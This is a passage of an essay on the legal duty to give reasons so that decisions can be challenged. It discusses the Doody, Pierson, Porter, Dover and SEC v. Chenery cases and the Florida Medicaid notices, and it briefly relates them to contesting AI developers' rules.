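# Giving reasons so that decisions can be challenged: the case law and its lessons for AI behavior rules

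## Why a decision with hidden grounds is hard to challenge

A duty to give reasons legally requires a decision-maker, usually a court or a public authority, to explain a decision to the people it affects. Legal systems impose this duty unevenly. In the United States, the Social Security Administration instructs its staff, in *Appeals of the Initial Determination Notice* (2024), that every notice of a first decision on a claim must state the decision, the reasons for it, and the claimant's right to appeal. British and Australian courts have not imposed a general duty on administrators, although the Scottish Government describes the cases in which an administrator owes no reasons as increasingly rare. Cane (2015), in *Records, Reasons and Rationality in Judicial Control of Administrative Power*, links the stronger American duty to the larger role in American law of the administrative record,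 roughly the file behind a decision.

The functional argument for a duty to give reasons is that a right of appeal is of little use without them. Courts have relied on this argument in disputes over prison terms and welfare payments. Beck (2017), in *The Constitutional Duty to Give Reasons for Judicial Decisions*, finds it in Australian judgments alongside two newer arguments. One is that having to explain a decision may make officials and judges more careful, and the other is that published explanations let others predict how the next case will go. The functional argument also bears on the general instructions that AI developers write for their models, since the people affected by those instructions may want to dispute them.

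### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman in Britain applies for New Style Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. The benefits office refuses, telling her only that she does not meet the conditions. *Ask for an explanation*, by the charity Turn2us, lists several possible reasons for such a refusal. She may have missed a medical assessment without good cause, failed to return a questionnaire in time, or scored too few points to pass the assessment. In this example, the official believed she had missed the assessment, but the clinic had cancelled it.

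The official's belief is the *ground* of the decision, meaning a consideration that actually influenced the decision-maker, whether or not anyone outside the office learns of it. A *stated reason* is what the decision-maker tells others the ground was, and it may be incomplete or untrue. The line about conditions is a nearly useless stated reason. The *record* is the documents and evidence the official had at the time, here the questionnaire and an appointment log with a wrong entry.

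She has two formal ways to challenge the decision. In an *appeal*, she asks another body, such as a tribunal, to decide her claim again and replace the outcome if it is wrong. In a *review*, a court or other outsider checks whether the office acted lawfully and reached its decision properly, but does not decide the claim again. More broadly, *contestation* means any organized challenge by the people a decision or rule affects. It includes appeals, reviews and public objections that the decision-maker must answer, as when a claimants' association makes the department respond to complaints about how clinics log cancellations.

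If the office told her the reason for its decision, she could send in the clinic's cancellation message the same afternoon. Instead, she will probably spend weeks collecting medical evidence about an illness that nobody at the office has questioned.

### The argument

1. A person who challenges a decision must show a defect in it.
2. Many defects lie in the grounds and not in the outcome. The decision-maker may have got a fact wrong, misread the law, counted something irrelevant, pursued an improper purpose, or treated like cases differently.
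3. Only the decision-maker knows the grounds.
4. So, for defects of that kind, a right of challenge is empty unless the decision-maker discloses the grounds.

The 1995 English case *Matson* shows how completely an outcome can hide a decision's defects. As Thomas (1996) recounts in *Aldermen, Reasons and Judicial Review*, voters in a City of London ward elected Mr. Matson as alderman by 54 votes to 15, but by ancient custom the Court of Aldermen had to approve him. Its members questioned him for about 40 minutes, asking among other things whether he had encouraged somebody to stand for another office contrary to custom, which he denied. They then rejected him by secret ballot, 17 votes to 1, without explaining why.

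That outcome was not unlawful on its face, because the aldermen had the power to reject him. But it did not show whether they had disbelieved his denial or ignored the matter altogether, and the Court of Appeal said that it could not judge what importance they had attached to it. Thomas adds that the judges could not tell whether the aldermen had relied on something irrelevant, pursued an improper purpose or acted in bad faith, and calls a refusal of reasons a "de facto denial of judicial review". The court ordered the aldermen to reconsider and reach a reasoned decision, but it based the order on fairness to Matson, and one judge expressly left open the functional argument that judicial review depends on reasons. The House of Lords had already accepted a version of that argument in *Doody* (1993), a case about life prisoners' minimum terms.

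Inconsistency is a partial exception, because a claimant can sometimes see that a neighbor in the same position got a different result. But the difference may be justified, and the claimant cannot tell without knowing the grounds.

In a recent case about Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, Florida's lawyers argued that outsiders could work out the grounds of a decision for themselves. From 2023 the state rechecked the people it had kept enrolled during the COVID-19 pandemic and ended coverage for those it found over the income limit. Its notices left out the income it had attributed to them, the household size it had used and the limit it had applied. The state replied that the rules were public and that other help was available.

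The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in its *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), rejected this. A reader can learn from public rules what the state should do, but not what it did with her pay slips. The rules were also barely usable. One witness with a master's degree needed a few months, and help from colleagues and lawyers, to learn to use the policy manual and the income table. A federal appeals court affirmed the decision in November 2026. Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* that even state employees sometimes could not tell whose coverage was ending or why.

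That last detail suggests that the third premise may be too generous to decision-makers, because an office that keeps a poor record can lose track of its own grounds. Florida's computer system deleted the screen with the income calculation whenever the state ended someone's coverage for financial reasons, so call-center staff had to reconstruct the decision.

The first premise holds only in a weaker form in some systems. In Florida, the state must prove that a recipient is ineligible, but she gets a hearing only if she asks for one, and she needs some cause to ask. Florida's lawyers argued that a recipient should have some basis for disputing the termination before she could demand a better notice. The court answered that this "puts the cart before the horse", since she needs the notice to find out whether she has a basis.

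General rules, like individual decisions, are hard to challenge when their grounds are hidden. In *Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a US agency had not disclosed the data behind a food safety rule.

### What reasons supply at each stage of a challenge

Someone has to decide whether to challenge a decision, choose what to contest, gather evidence and put the case to a body that will judge it. If the challenge succeeds, someone has to correct the decision. Hidden grounds make each of these steps harder, in different ways.

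To challenge a decision, people first need to know whether something may have gone wrong. The English Court of Appeal observed in *Flannery v Halifax*, quoted by the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, that a losing party without reasons will not know whether the court has misdirected itself, and so whether an appeal is available. Kimber Taylor, one of the Florida claimants, was in a worse position. Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), who write for an organization that represented the claimants, report in *Case Explainer* that the state's notice to her gave no reason. The call center told her that she made too much money, although the law protected her coverage and her newborn son's whatever she earned. She assumed the call center was right and incurred medical bills that Medicaid should have paid.

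The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. In Florida, a supervisor went through the decision with recipients only after they appealed, and the district court found no evidence that the state told them beforehand to expect this. For much of the period, the state also warned recipients that they would have to repay benefits if they lost. A recipient deciding whether to appeal therefore knew that she might owe money but knew almost nothing about her chances of winning.

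A person who decides to challenge a decision must still choose what to dispute in it. Ombudsman Western Australia, in *Giving reasons for decisions* (2009), advises officials that reasons let people see which issues they will have to address. A case from Alaska shows how hard the choice is without reasons. In 2006 the state began reassessing disabled people who received care at home. Nurses scored each person on a thirteen-page form, and the state used the scores to reduce the services of 901 people. It sent them the resulting plan, which listed the minutes allowed for bathing and other activities, but it did not send the scores. A recipient therefore could not tell whether the nurse had misjudged her mobility, her memory or something else.

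In *Baker v. State, DHSS* (2008), the Supreme Court of Alaska asked whether the form had played a role in setting the hours, and whether it would help the recipient understand the reduction, check the assessment, and prepare a defense if she appealed. The court found that the form had played a significant role and could help recipients decide whether to appeal. It held that the notices were inadequate and added that enclosing the form would make them adequate.

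People need to know which part of a decision to contest before they can tell what evidence would help them. In *Billington v. Underwood* (1980), a public housing case that the Florida district court cites, a federal appeals court required a refusal to be specific enough for the applicant to prepare rebuttal evidence. Jennifer V., a Florida mother of seven, had nothing specific to rebut. According to Avery and colleagues, she and her husband realized only after hiring lawyers that the state might have left members of the household out of its count. If the notice had stated the household size, she could have checked it easily. People who appealed received a packet of documents at least seven days before the hearing, but even that packet lacked the actual income calculation.

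Hidden grounds are a greater obstacle in a review than in an appeal. A tribunal hearing an appeal can take fresh evidence and decide the claim itself, so it may reach the right outcome without knowing why the official refused. A court conducting a review has to examine the grounds, and without them it is in the same position as the judges in *Matson*. Reasons are adequate if they are full enough to show the reader what the decision-maker decided on the main disputed points, and why. The leading Scottish test of adequacy, from the *Wordie* case of 1984, reflects the court's need to know the grounds. In the passage that the Scottish Government quotes, the judge required that reasons leave both "the informed reader and the court" in no real doubt.

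Reversing a wrong decision does not always fix the error behind it. After the lawsuit had begun, Florida ended coverage for Jennifer V.'s one-year-old a second time because of the same error. Revealing the grounds for one person's decision can also help others. State officials acknowledged at trial that their computer system made recurring mistakes. One was ending coverage two months after a pregnancy when the law provides twelve, a mistake that every new mother in the program had an interest in someone discovering.

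### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an office refuses 100 claims, 20 of them wrongly. An appeal costs the claimant 300 in fees, lost wages and time, and a win is worth 1,000. The claimants know the office's error rate but have no other information about whether their own refusals were wrong.

If the office gives no reasons, every claimant has the same one-in-five chance of winning an appeal. The expected gain is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which is less than the 300 an appeal costs, so nobody appeals and all 20 errors stand.

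If the office gives reasons, 16 of the 20 people it has wrongly refused spot what looks like an error. So do 4 of the 80 it has rightly refused, because they have misunderstood something. These 20 people appeal. Since 16 of them will win, each has an expected gain of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, well above the cost of appealing. The tribunal corrects 16 errors, and the other four remain because the claimants don't notice them.

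Knowing the reasons lets people judge whether their case is worth appealing. If all 100 had appealed without knowing them, they would have spent 30,000 in total to win 20,000. The 20 who appeal after seeing the reasons spend 6,000 to win 16,000.

The result depends above all on the assumption that the tribunal always finds the truth. If it recognizes only half of the real errors and never upholds a mistaken appeal, the expected gain with reasons falls to 400 and the number of corrections to 8. If it recognizes fewer than three in eight real errors, the expected gain drops below 300, and people don't appeal even though they can see the error.

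The example also depends on other assumptions. The stated reasons have to be true. Florida falsely told some people who were losing full Medicaid that they would receive the "same type of assistance" in another program, and someone who believes that has no cause to appeal. Claimants have to weigh money rationally and have no private information about their own cases, and neither is very realistic. Appealing has to be expensive enough to deter people who don't know the grounds for their refusal. If appeals were free, or if more than 30 percent of refusals were wrong, everyone would appeal even without being given reasons. Finally, the example keeps the number of errors fixed, although officials who must explain their decisions may well make fewer.

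### Where the argument stops

Some defects are visible from the outcome alone. The Supreme Court of Alaska gave the example of a recipient who thinks that fifteen minutes, twice a day, is too little time to prepare light meals. She can appeal because she knows how long it takes to make a sandwich. Other decisions look irrational on their face. Thomas points out that disclosing the reasons for such a decision may vindicate it by showing that it only seemed irrational.

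Courts also disagree about how much detail a challenger needs. In *Adams v. Harris* (1981), on disability benefits, a federal appeals court accepted notices made up of stock paragraphs while conceding that they might not help claimants decide whether to request a hearing. The Florida district court distinguished the case partly because those claimants were applying for a benefit, while the Floridians were losing one they already had. That difference affects how much a person stands to lose, but stock paragraphs are no more informative to an applicant than to a recipient. Courts have been more willing to accept standard notices when a legislature changed the rules for everybody at once. This fits the functional argument better, because the main ground of each decision is then a public statute.

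The argument also does not settle how much disclosure is worth the effort. Alaska conceded that enclosing the form was simple, but in Florida, the court stopped short of requiring the state to print information that its computer system did not store.

Reasons can help someone challenge a decision only if there is a right to challenge it and a body to hear the challenge. Beck recounts that an early rationale in Australia for requiring judges to give reasons was that silence would frustrate an appeal, but the courts later applied the duty whether or not an appeal was available. The need to protect appeals cannot by itself justify that extension, and the High Court turned to other considerations, such as the principle that courts work in public. *Reason-giving in administrative law* lists among the virtues of reasons that they can communicate respect, which would favor explaining a decision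 even to someone with no prospect of changing it.

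## Life prisoners and the undisclosed minimum term: Doody, 1993

In *Doody*, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, applied the functional argument to ministers' private decisions about how many years a murderer had to serve before being considered for release. The judges justified disclosure in two ways, which lead to different duties. One of the four prisoners later went back to court with the reasons he had won, and his second case shows how much they helped him.

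### How ministers set the minimum term

English judges must sentence murderers to life imprisonment, but the state eventually releases most of them. From 1983 the Home Secretary, the minister then responsible for prisons, treated the sentence as having two parts. The prisoner first served a minimum term, which lawyers call the tariff or the penal element, for retribution and deterrence. He then stayed in prison for as long as he seemed too dangerous to release.

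In the House of Lords case *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), Lord Mustill describes how ministers set a life prisoner's minimum term. The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England, gave the Home Secretary confidential advice on its length. The Home Secretary or a junior minister weighed this advice against other matters, including public confidence in the justice system, and set the term. In sample periods between 1984 and 1988, ministers set a longer term than the trial judge had recommended in 30 to 60 percent of cases.

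The prisoner learned only the date on which the Parole Board would first review his case. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, explained in a statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1993) that this review normally took place three years before the minimum term ended, so a prisoner could work out when his term ended by adding three years to the date. A prisoner whose minimum term was longer than 20 years could not work it out.

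Stephen Doody, John Pierson, Elfed Smart and Kenneth Pegg received life sentences for murder between 1985 and 1987. They had worked out that their minimum terms were 15 years, at most 20 years, 12 years and 11 years respectively. None of them knew the minister's reasons for choosing those terms. They wanted the reasons partly out of curiosity about their own futures, and partly because they hoped to find errors of fact or reasoning. They could then ask the minister to change his mind or, if he refused, challenge the decision in court.

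### Two arguments for disclosure

The Home Secretary's lawyers argued that a murderer knows what he did and can work out from it why he was given that term. Florida's lawyers later made a similar argument about public Medicaid rules. Mustill replied, and the other four judges agreed, that the prisoner knew the evidence at his trial but not how the judge and the minister had assessed it, or whether the minister had seen other material. Ministers and judges often disagreed about the right term, so it could not have been obvious from the crime.

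Mustill's argument from representations concerns what the prisoner needs before the minister decides. Both sides accepted that the prisoner could write to the minister and argue for a shorter term. But he could not argue usefully without knowing what counted against him, and the minister plainly weighed the judges' advice. The minister therefore had to tell him the substance of that advice, including the judges' reasons, before deciding. Otherwise the prisoner might fail to answer "some supposed fact which he could controvert", or some opinion or policy that he could have disputed.

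The minister had to disclose only the gist of what the judges had written about the minimum term. The minister could withhold the document itself and anything they had written about other matters, such as the risk of releasing the prisoner. Courts have since had to decide how much detail a gist must include when the evidence is secret.

The argument from representations does not depend on judicial review. The prisoner is trying to persuade the minister, so the prisoner would need the gist even if no court could examine the decision.

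Mustill considered whether prisoners should be given reasons after the decision by comparing a murderer with a man convicted of several armed robberies. The robber can find out the usual range of sentences, hear his lawyer discuss it with the judge, and listen to the judge explain the sentence. The murderer got a review date with no explanation. "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that," Mustill wrote, and he concluded that this was unfair.

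Lord Mustill then gave a second argument for requiring the minister to disclose his reasons, which can be called the argument from detection. Courts could review the minister's decision, but a prisoner who knew only the facts of his crime and the length of his term had virtually no means of telling whether the minister had gone wrong. Mustill reasoned that there ought to be an effective way to detect the kinds of error that would entitle a court to intervene, and that in practice this required disclosure. The argument applies only where a court has the power to intervene. Mustill had already reached his conclusion on grounds of fairness, so *Doody* does not show that the argument from detection is enough on its own.

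The Lords made three declarations. The Home Secretary had to let a prisoner submit written representations before setting the date of his first review. Before that, he had to tell the prisoner what term the judges had recommended and any other relevant opinion they had given about it. If he departed from the recommended term, he had to explain why. Mustill's reasoning would have supported a duty to explain every minimum term, but the prisoners had not asked for that and he did not order it.

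The prisoners lost on other points. The judges' advice did not bind the minister, and he could leave the decision to a junior colleague. Mustill also warned that a difference between the judges' figure and the minister's would not be enough to win a review. Prisoners would have to show that the minister might have reached his decision through a faulty process.

### What John Pierson did with his reasons

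A month after the judgment, Howard announced that he would tell every prisoner serving a mandatory life sentence what the judges had recommended and what the minister had decided. Some had waited years to find out. The Independent's *The killers who will never go free* includes the letter that Myra Hindley, a child murderer, received in December 1994 about a decision made in July 1990. Howard also said that a minimum term was only an initial view, and that he or a successor could increase the term in exceptional cases.

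Pierson shot and killed his parents in 1984 as they slept in their farmhouse (Ward, 1995, *Howard clashes with court over killer's sentence*). The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice recommended 15 years, but in 1988 the Home Office, under Douglas Hurd, set the term at 20.

In August 1993, after *Doody*, the Home Office told Pierson both figures and explained the difference. According to Tan (1995), in *Home Secretary's decision on lifer unlawful*, it said that 15 years would have been appropriate for a single premeditated murder, but this was a double murder.

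Pierson's representations addressed that ground directly. Nobody had ever alleged that he had planned the killings. The two deaths were part of a single incident, and the judges had obviously known that there were two victims when they recommended 15 years. He needed no new evidence for any of this, and he could have said it in 1988 if he had known that the minister was assuming premeditation.

In May 1994 Howard conceded that it would be wrong to treat the murders as premeditated and accepted that they were a single incident, but he kept the term at 20 years.

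Disclosure had therefore worked as Mustill expected. Pierson had found a factual error and the minister had admitted it, but the minister had not shortened the term. Pierson applied for judicial review. In November 1995 Mr Justice Turner quashed the decision, because there was no explanation of how the minister had reached the same figure without the two aggravating factors. Ward describes this as the first successful challenge to a life prisoner's minimum term set by a Home Secretary.

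Less than a month later, the Court of Appeal restored the 20 years, as Tan (1995) recounts in *LAW REPORT*. It held that Howard simply took a more serious view of the crime than his predecessor, who had thought 15 years would be enough without the aggravating factors. The court did not consider Howard's disagreement irrational.

Pierson won in the House of Lords in July 1997, by three votes to two. O'Hanlon (1997), in *Law Report*, sets out what each judge in the majority relied on:

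- Lord Goff pointed to the policy that applied when the minister first set the term. Under that policy the minister could not later increase it unless the prisoner received a custodial sentence for another offence. Howard should therefore have reduced the 20 years, which his predecessor had fixed under a misapprehension.
- Lord Steyn compared setting a minimum term to sentencing. A judge cannot retrospectively increase a lawful sentence, and Parliament had not given the Home Secretary a power to do so.
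- Lord Hope held that a Home Secretary had no general power to increase a term once he had fixed and communicated it. In a passage quoted in *Regina v Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex Parte Pierson*, he said that fairness does not allow a more severe punishment to replace the one a person already knows about.

The ruling rested on a limit to the minister's power to increase a punishment, not on the factual errors, which Howard had already corrected, or on any failure to give reasons. But Pierson could hardly have made the argument without the disclosed reasons. The term was 20 years both before and after his representations, so a reader could recognize the increase only by knowing that the first figure included extra years for aggravating factors that the minister later withdrew.

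The case supports the claim that hidden grounds block a challenge, but it also shows how little a successful challenge may achieve when the decision-maker has wide discretion. Howard could accept every factual correction and reach the same figure on a different ground. Two of the five judges would have let him do so. Pierson won, but the victory did not give him a shorter term. The next Home Secretary, Jack Straw, said in a statement in Hansard (1997) that he would invite new representations and then set the term again at the level he considered appropriate. Straw also noted that a different majority of the judges had accepted that ministers could sometimes increase a term, and he intended to keep that power.

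Another prisoner, John Cadman, did better without going to court. He was 18 when he and an accomplice killed three elderly people during burglaries. As the High Court's *Cadman, Re Criminal Justice Act 2003* (2006) records, the judges recommended 15 and 18 years, and a minister chose 30. Cadman learned of this in October 1994 because of *Doody*, made representations, and had his term cut to 25 years in 1998. The letter announcing the cut mentioned his remorse and his age at the time of the killings, but did not identify what had changed the minister's mind. His case is therefore weaker evidence than Pierson's that disclosing the grounds for a decision helps the prisoner.

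Cadman's file also recorded that the first minister had called the judges' recommendations "grossly irresponsible". A summary of the reasons for choosing 30 years could easily leave this out, although a court might think it relevant to whether the minister had considered the advice fairly.

The practice ended a few years later. LCCSA's *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Anderson* (2002), a note by a solicitors' association, reports the Lords' ruling that the Home Secretary, as a member of the executive, could not set these terms at all.

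### How full the reasons must be

*Doody* left open how detailed a decision-maker's reasons must be. The House of Lords answered that question in a planning case, *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), often called *Porter (No 2)*. Linda Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on protected land outside London, without planning permission. An inspector allowed her to stay because her Gypsy status, chronic ill-health and lack of another site together amounted to "very special circumstances". A previous inspector had refused her in 1998, so the new inspector also explained that her health had since become much worse and that the council no longer had any free pitches.

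The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, partly because it wanted a much fuller analysis of why hardship should override planning policy. The Lords restored it. Lord Brown drew his test of adequate reasons from earlier planning cases. The reasons must show what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues" and why, and they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful. They can be brief and need not address every argument, and the detail required depends on the issues. Courts should read them as letters to people who already know what the dispute is about.

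In the passage quoted in *South Buckinghamshire District Council and Another v Porter (No 2)*, Brown also requires that the challenger has "genuinely been substantially prejudiced" by the lack of adequate reasons. An earlier judge, Lord Bridge, had described three ways this normally happens in planning disputes. The reasons may leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision was within the decision-maker's powers. They may prevent a disappointed developer from judging whether a different scheme would succeed. Or they may prevent opponents of a development from seeing what the decision means for future applications.

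A substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful counts as prejudice in itself, so a person challenging it has to show only that the reasons leave the question open, not that the decision was in fact unlawful. Otherwise the requirement to show prejudice could recreate the problem that reasons are meant to solve, because she can't easily prove that she has suffered from not knowing something she still doesn't know. The requirement mainly excludes complaints like the one against the inspector in Porter. His grounds were clear enough for the council to disagree with them, and the council had not pursued a complaint about his reasons on appeal. The Court of Appeal had raised the point itself.

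### Does the argument prove too much?

Mustill accepted "without hesitation" that English law recognized no general duty to give reasons. Yet if officials owe reasons wherever a court would need them to detect an error, they seem to owe reasons for nearly everything they do. English courts have continued to reject a general duty while adding duties to give reasons for one kind of decision after another.

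The problem came up again in a housing dispute near Dover. A developer wanted to build 521 homes in a valley within a protected landscape. The council's planning officers recommended allowing only 365 because of the harm to the most exposed part of the valley. The council's economic advisers thought the smaller scheme was viable, but the developer's consultants said it would lose money. In June 2013 the planning committee approved all 521 homes.

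The UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) recounts that the formal notice of permission ran to more than 50 pages and contained 183 conditions, but no statement of reasons. The minutes of the meeting explained little more. Some members had said that "effective screening" could minimize the harm to the landscape, although the officers had advised that screening would be largely ineffective over time. A reader could not tell whether the committee had rejected that advice or overlooked it. Only overlooking it would be a clear defect, so CPRE Kent, a countryside group opposed to the scheme, could not tell whether it had grounds for complaint.

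The council admitted that it had broken a specific duty in environmental assessment regulations to state its main reasons. The Supreme Court held that this failure undermined the permission's validity and upheld a ruling that quashed it. According to Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court on the duty to give reasons in planning cases*, the court also confirmed that the *Porter* standard applies to local councils as well as to inspectors and ministers.

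Lord Carnwath also said that the council would have had to give reasons even without the regulations, relying on *Doody* and the need for effective supervision by the courts. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court rejects appeal by council over reasons for planning decision* notes that he thought this point strictly unnecessary, so it carries less authority than the ruling itself.

Daly (2017), in *Case Comment*, objects that the rationale has a "potentially limitless scope", because courts can now review almost all administrative decisions. He points out that the Irish Supreme Court had already faced this difficulty in *Mallak* (2012). The justice minister had refused citizenship to Mallak, a Syrian refugee, without explanation, under a statute that gave the minister "absolute discretion". The court nevertheless held that without reasons Mallak could not tell whether he had a case for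 review, and the courts could not review the refusal effectively. Both points apply to any unexplained decision, but the court did not declare a duty to give reasons for every decision, and it left room for a minister to justify withholding them.

Carnwath proposed limits on the duty, which he expected to arise typically where a council grants permission against its officers' advice and despite substantial public opposition, for a project that departs significantly from the development plan or another important policy. Daly replies that these limits do not all follow from the need for supervision. Public opposition, for example, seems to matter because objectors who took part deserve a response out of respect. He thinks courts are balancing several values, including good administration and democracy, and that supervision is only part of the explanation.

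Daly is right about public opposition, since an error is just as well hidden when nobody opposes the scheme. But the officers' advice is different, because when a committee follows it, the officers' report usually shows the grounds. Carnwath mentioned an earlier case in which the court could treat the committee as having adopted the report's reasoning. If the committee departs from the advice, the report doesn't show its grounds for doing so. This limit comes from the functional argument itself, which requires disclosure only if the challenger can't discover the grounds another way.

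English courts have also used a less satisfactory limit. In a 1993 case about university research funding, which *Regina v Civil Service Appeal Board, Ex parte Cunningham* summarizes, the High Court said that a lack of reasons may be critical where a decision "appears aberrant". That keeps the duty narrow, but it helps the people who need reasons least, because a bizarre result is already a clue that something went wrong. Pierson had no such clue, because nothing about a term of up to 20 years for a double murder suggested a mistake about premeditation.

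We can also accept that the argument is broad and limit the burden instead. A duty to explain nearly every decision is alarming if each explanation must be long, but the inspector in Porter satisfied the Lords with a few paragraphs, so breadth seems a weaker objection than it first appears. The extra work is still a fair objection. In 2013 the British government abolished a ten-year-old rule that councils must give reasons for granting planning permission, to avoid unnecessary administrative work. Carnwath thought that courts could still require reasons where the public had no other way of learning them.

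*Cunningham*, the 1991 case Mustill drew on for his argument from detection, offers another way to limit the duty. A civil service board had awarded a prison officer compensation for unfair dismissal, but less than half of what an ordinary employment tribunal would probably have given him. The board gave no reasons, and he had no right of appeal. Lord Donaldson, one of the judges, distinguished the reasons a public body owes to the person affected from those it owes to a court. The duty to the court arises once a judge has found an arguable case that the decision was unlawful. A court can quash a decision simply because the body failed to give the person the reasons it owed them. If the body fails to explain itself to the court, the judges may infer that it had no good reason, but they do not have to.

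A duty to give reasons only to courts would be much less work for public bodies, because they would have to explain only the decisions that someone had already challenged with some success. But a person would have to show an arguable case before learning the grounds. The dismissed officer could do that because his award was visibly low. Most of the life prisoners could not, but *Doody* required the minister to give them reasons directly. Also, by the time a public body prepares an explanation for a court, it knows which points are under attack and has a motive to offer a better reason than the one it acted on.

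## Judging an agency by the reasons it gave at the time: SEC v. Chenery, 1943

An *after-the-fact justification*, which American lawyers call a post hoc rationalization, is a reason that officials first give after their decision is challenged. Such a reason may be sincere and even right, but in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on one. American courts still apply the rule from that case when they review federal agencies.

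### The managers' shares

The Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company for water, gas and electric utilities. In 1937 its managers filed a plan to reorganize it under a statute meant to curb abuses in such companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had to decide whether the plan was "fair and equitable" and whether it would harm investors or the public.

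The managers controlled the company through a special class of voting shares. The SEC would not accept their first three plans because they gave those shares a stake in the new company. The fourth plan, from March 1940, canceled the voting shares and gave almost all of the new company to owners of the old company's preferred stock, a class of shares that usually ranks ahead of common stock for dividends. Between November 1937 and June 1940, the managers bought 12,407 preferred shares on the open market, nearly 8 percent of the total, for about $328,000. The plan would have turned these shares into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The managers admitted that they had bought the shares to protect their interests in the company.

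The SEC found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. But it ruled that managers in charge of a reorganization have duties like those of a trustee and may not trade in the company's shares while their plans are pending. It made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest, while some 6,000 other owners of preferred stock could exchange theirs for shares in the new company. It said it based this decision on principles of equity, the rules of fair dealing that courts had developed for people in positions of trust.

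### Why the better ground came too late

That reason was legally wrong. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, pointed out that courts did not forbid directors to buy their own company's shares merely because they were directors, and the SEC conceded this. The precedents it had cited dealt with other matters, such as the duties of formal trustees and a scheme to defraud creditors.

The SEC's lawyers defended the order before the justices on a different ground. They argued that managers start a reorganization and largely control its timing, and that the agency's long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule even if each purchase was honest. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC had broad powers to deal with such dangers, and that some abuses might be so subtle that only a flat ban would work. But the SEC had not imposed the order for that reason, and the Court had to judge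 the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

Frankfurter's main argument was that a court may not make a decision that the law assigns to someone else. An appeals court can uphold a lower court's judgment on a new legal ground, because it could have decided the legal point itself, but not on a ground that depends on a fact only a jury may find. Similarly, Congress had left it to the SEC to set policy for reorganizations. If the justices upheld the order on a policy that the SEC had never adopted, they would be making the policy themselves.

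This argument is about protecting the agency's authority, and it would hold even if nobody cared about the challenger. But the functional argument also depends on the rule, because disclosing a reason is of limited use if the decision-maker can replace it as soon as the challenger refutes it. The managers had shown that the SEC was wrong about equity. If the lawyers' new ground had counted, the managers would have had to answer, in their last court, a claim about how reorganizations work in practice. The SEC had made no findings on that claim, so the managers had little occasion to bring evidence against it earlier.

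Suppose that any of four grounds could support a decision, and that a challenger has an independent 70 percent chance of refuting each one. If the agency must stand by a single ground, she wins 70 percent of the time. If it can switch whenever a ground fails, she must refute all four, and her chance falls to 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The agency could get the same protection by stating all four grounds at the start. But then she would know the grounds before paying for a lawsuit, and officials would have had to think about each one when they made the decision.

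Three justices dissented. Justice Hugo Black thought it perfectly clear that the SEC had acted because insiders should not profit from a reorganization they were running. The SEC had found the terms detrimental to investors, and in his view it had cited court decisions only to support its own conclusion. He predicted that the ruling would merely make the agency "use more words". Black was right about the finding, but the SEC had also written that it was only applying principles that courts had already announced. A challenger who relied on that statement would have prepared her case on those principles.

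### The same result on new reasons

The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the managers asked the SEC to treat their shares like everyone else's. The SEC refused in February 1945, this time relying on the 1935 statute and its own experience. It reasoned that managers could affect the share price through their decisions on accounting and dividends, could amend the reorganization plan at any time, and had special opportunities to learn early what the agency thought of it. If they were also buying shares, they would be tempted to use these powers to encourage other owners to sell cheaply. The SEC accepted that these particular managers had acted in good faith but thought this irrelevant, because it would be practically impossible to prove that such purchases had done no harm.

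A lower court thought the 1943 ruling barred the SEC from reaching the same result on new grounds. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the SEC. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote that the first ruling had rejected only the reasons for the order, so the agency's mistake did not entitle the managers to the profit. The SEC had to consider the question afresh, and it could reach the same answer on a proper ground. Murphy added that an agency must state its ground clearly, so that a court does not have "to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

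The new ground was largely the one the SEC's lawyers had argued in 1943, but the commissioners had now adopted it themselves in a reasoned decision. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that this made judicial review "a hopeless formality", since the order, the evidence and the statute were all the same as before. Frankfurter, who had written the first opinion, joined him. Jackson also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience of a problem that, by the majority's own account, the agency had never faced.

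The managers' first victory led to a second SEC decision with a ground they could attack directly, but it did not get them the shares. The dispute lasted from 1941 to 1947. The managers argued that the SEC could not take away their profit without finding that they had done something wrong, and that it could ban such purchases only by a general rule for the future. The Court rejected both arguments, but it had to address the SEC's use of a new standard to judge purchases made years earlier. Murphy held that the harm of applying a standard retroactively must be weighed against the harm of defeating the statute's purpose. Jackson considered the retroactivity a serious flaw.

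John Pierson, the life prisoner, also faced the same result again on a new ground, but he won because that result was unlawful, whereas the SEC had a lawful ground available. A challenger who defeats an agency's reasons therefore gets a new decision, which helps most when the agency has no other lawful ground or when its officials are willing to change their minds. An agency that keeps offering new grounds can still make her refute all of them, but it has to make a new decision each time, and she can see the next ground before deciding whether to continue.

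### When the agency gives no reasons

The rule in *Chenery* depends on the agency having stated a reason. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision for which the agency had given none. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. Otherwise, the project had to include all possible planning to minimize the harm. In 1969 Secretary Volpe gave final approval to a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The highway would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest. Neither Volpe nor his predecessor, who had endorsed the route in 1968, explained why the road could not go around the park.

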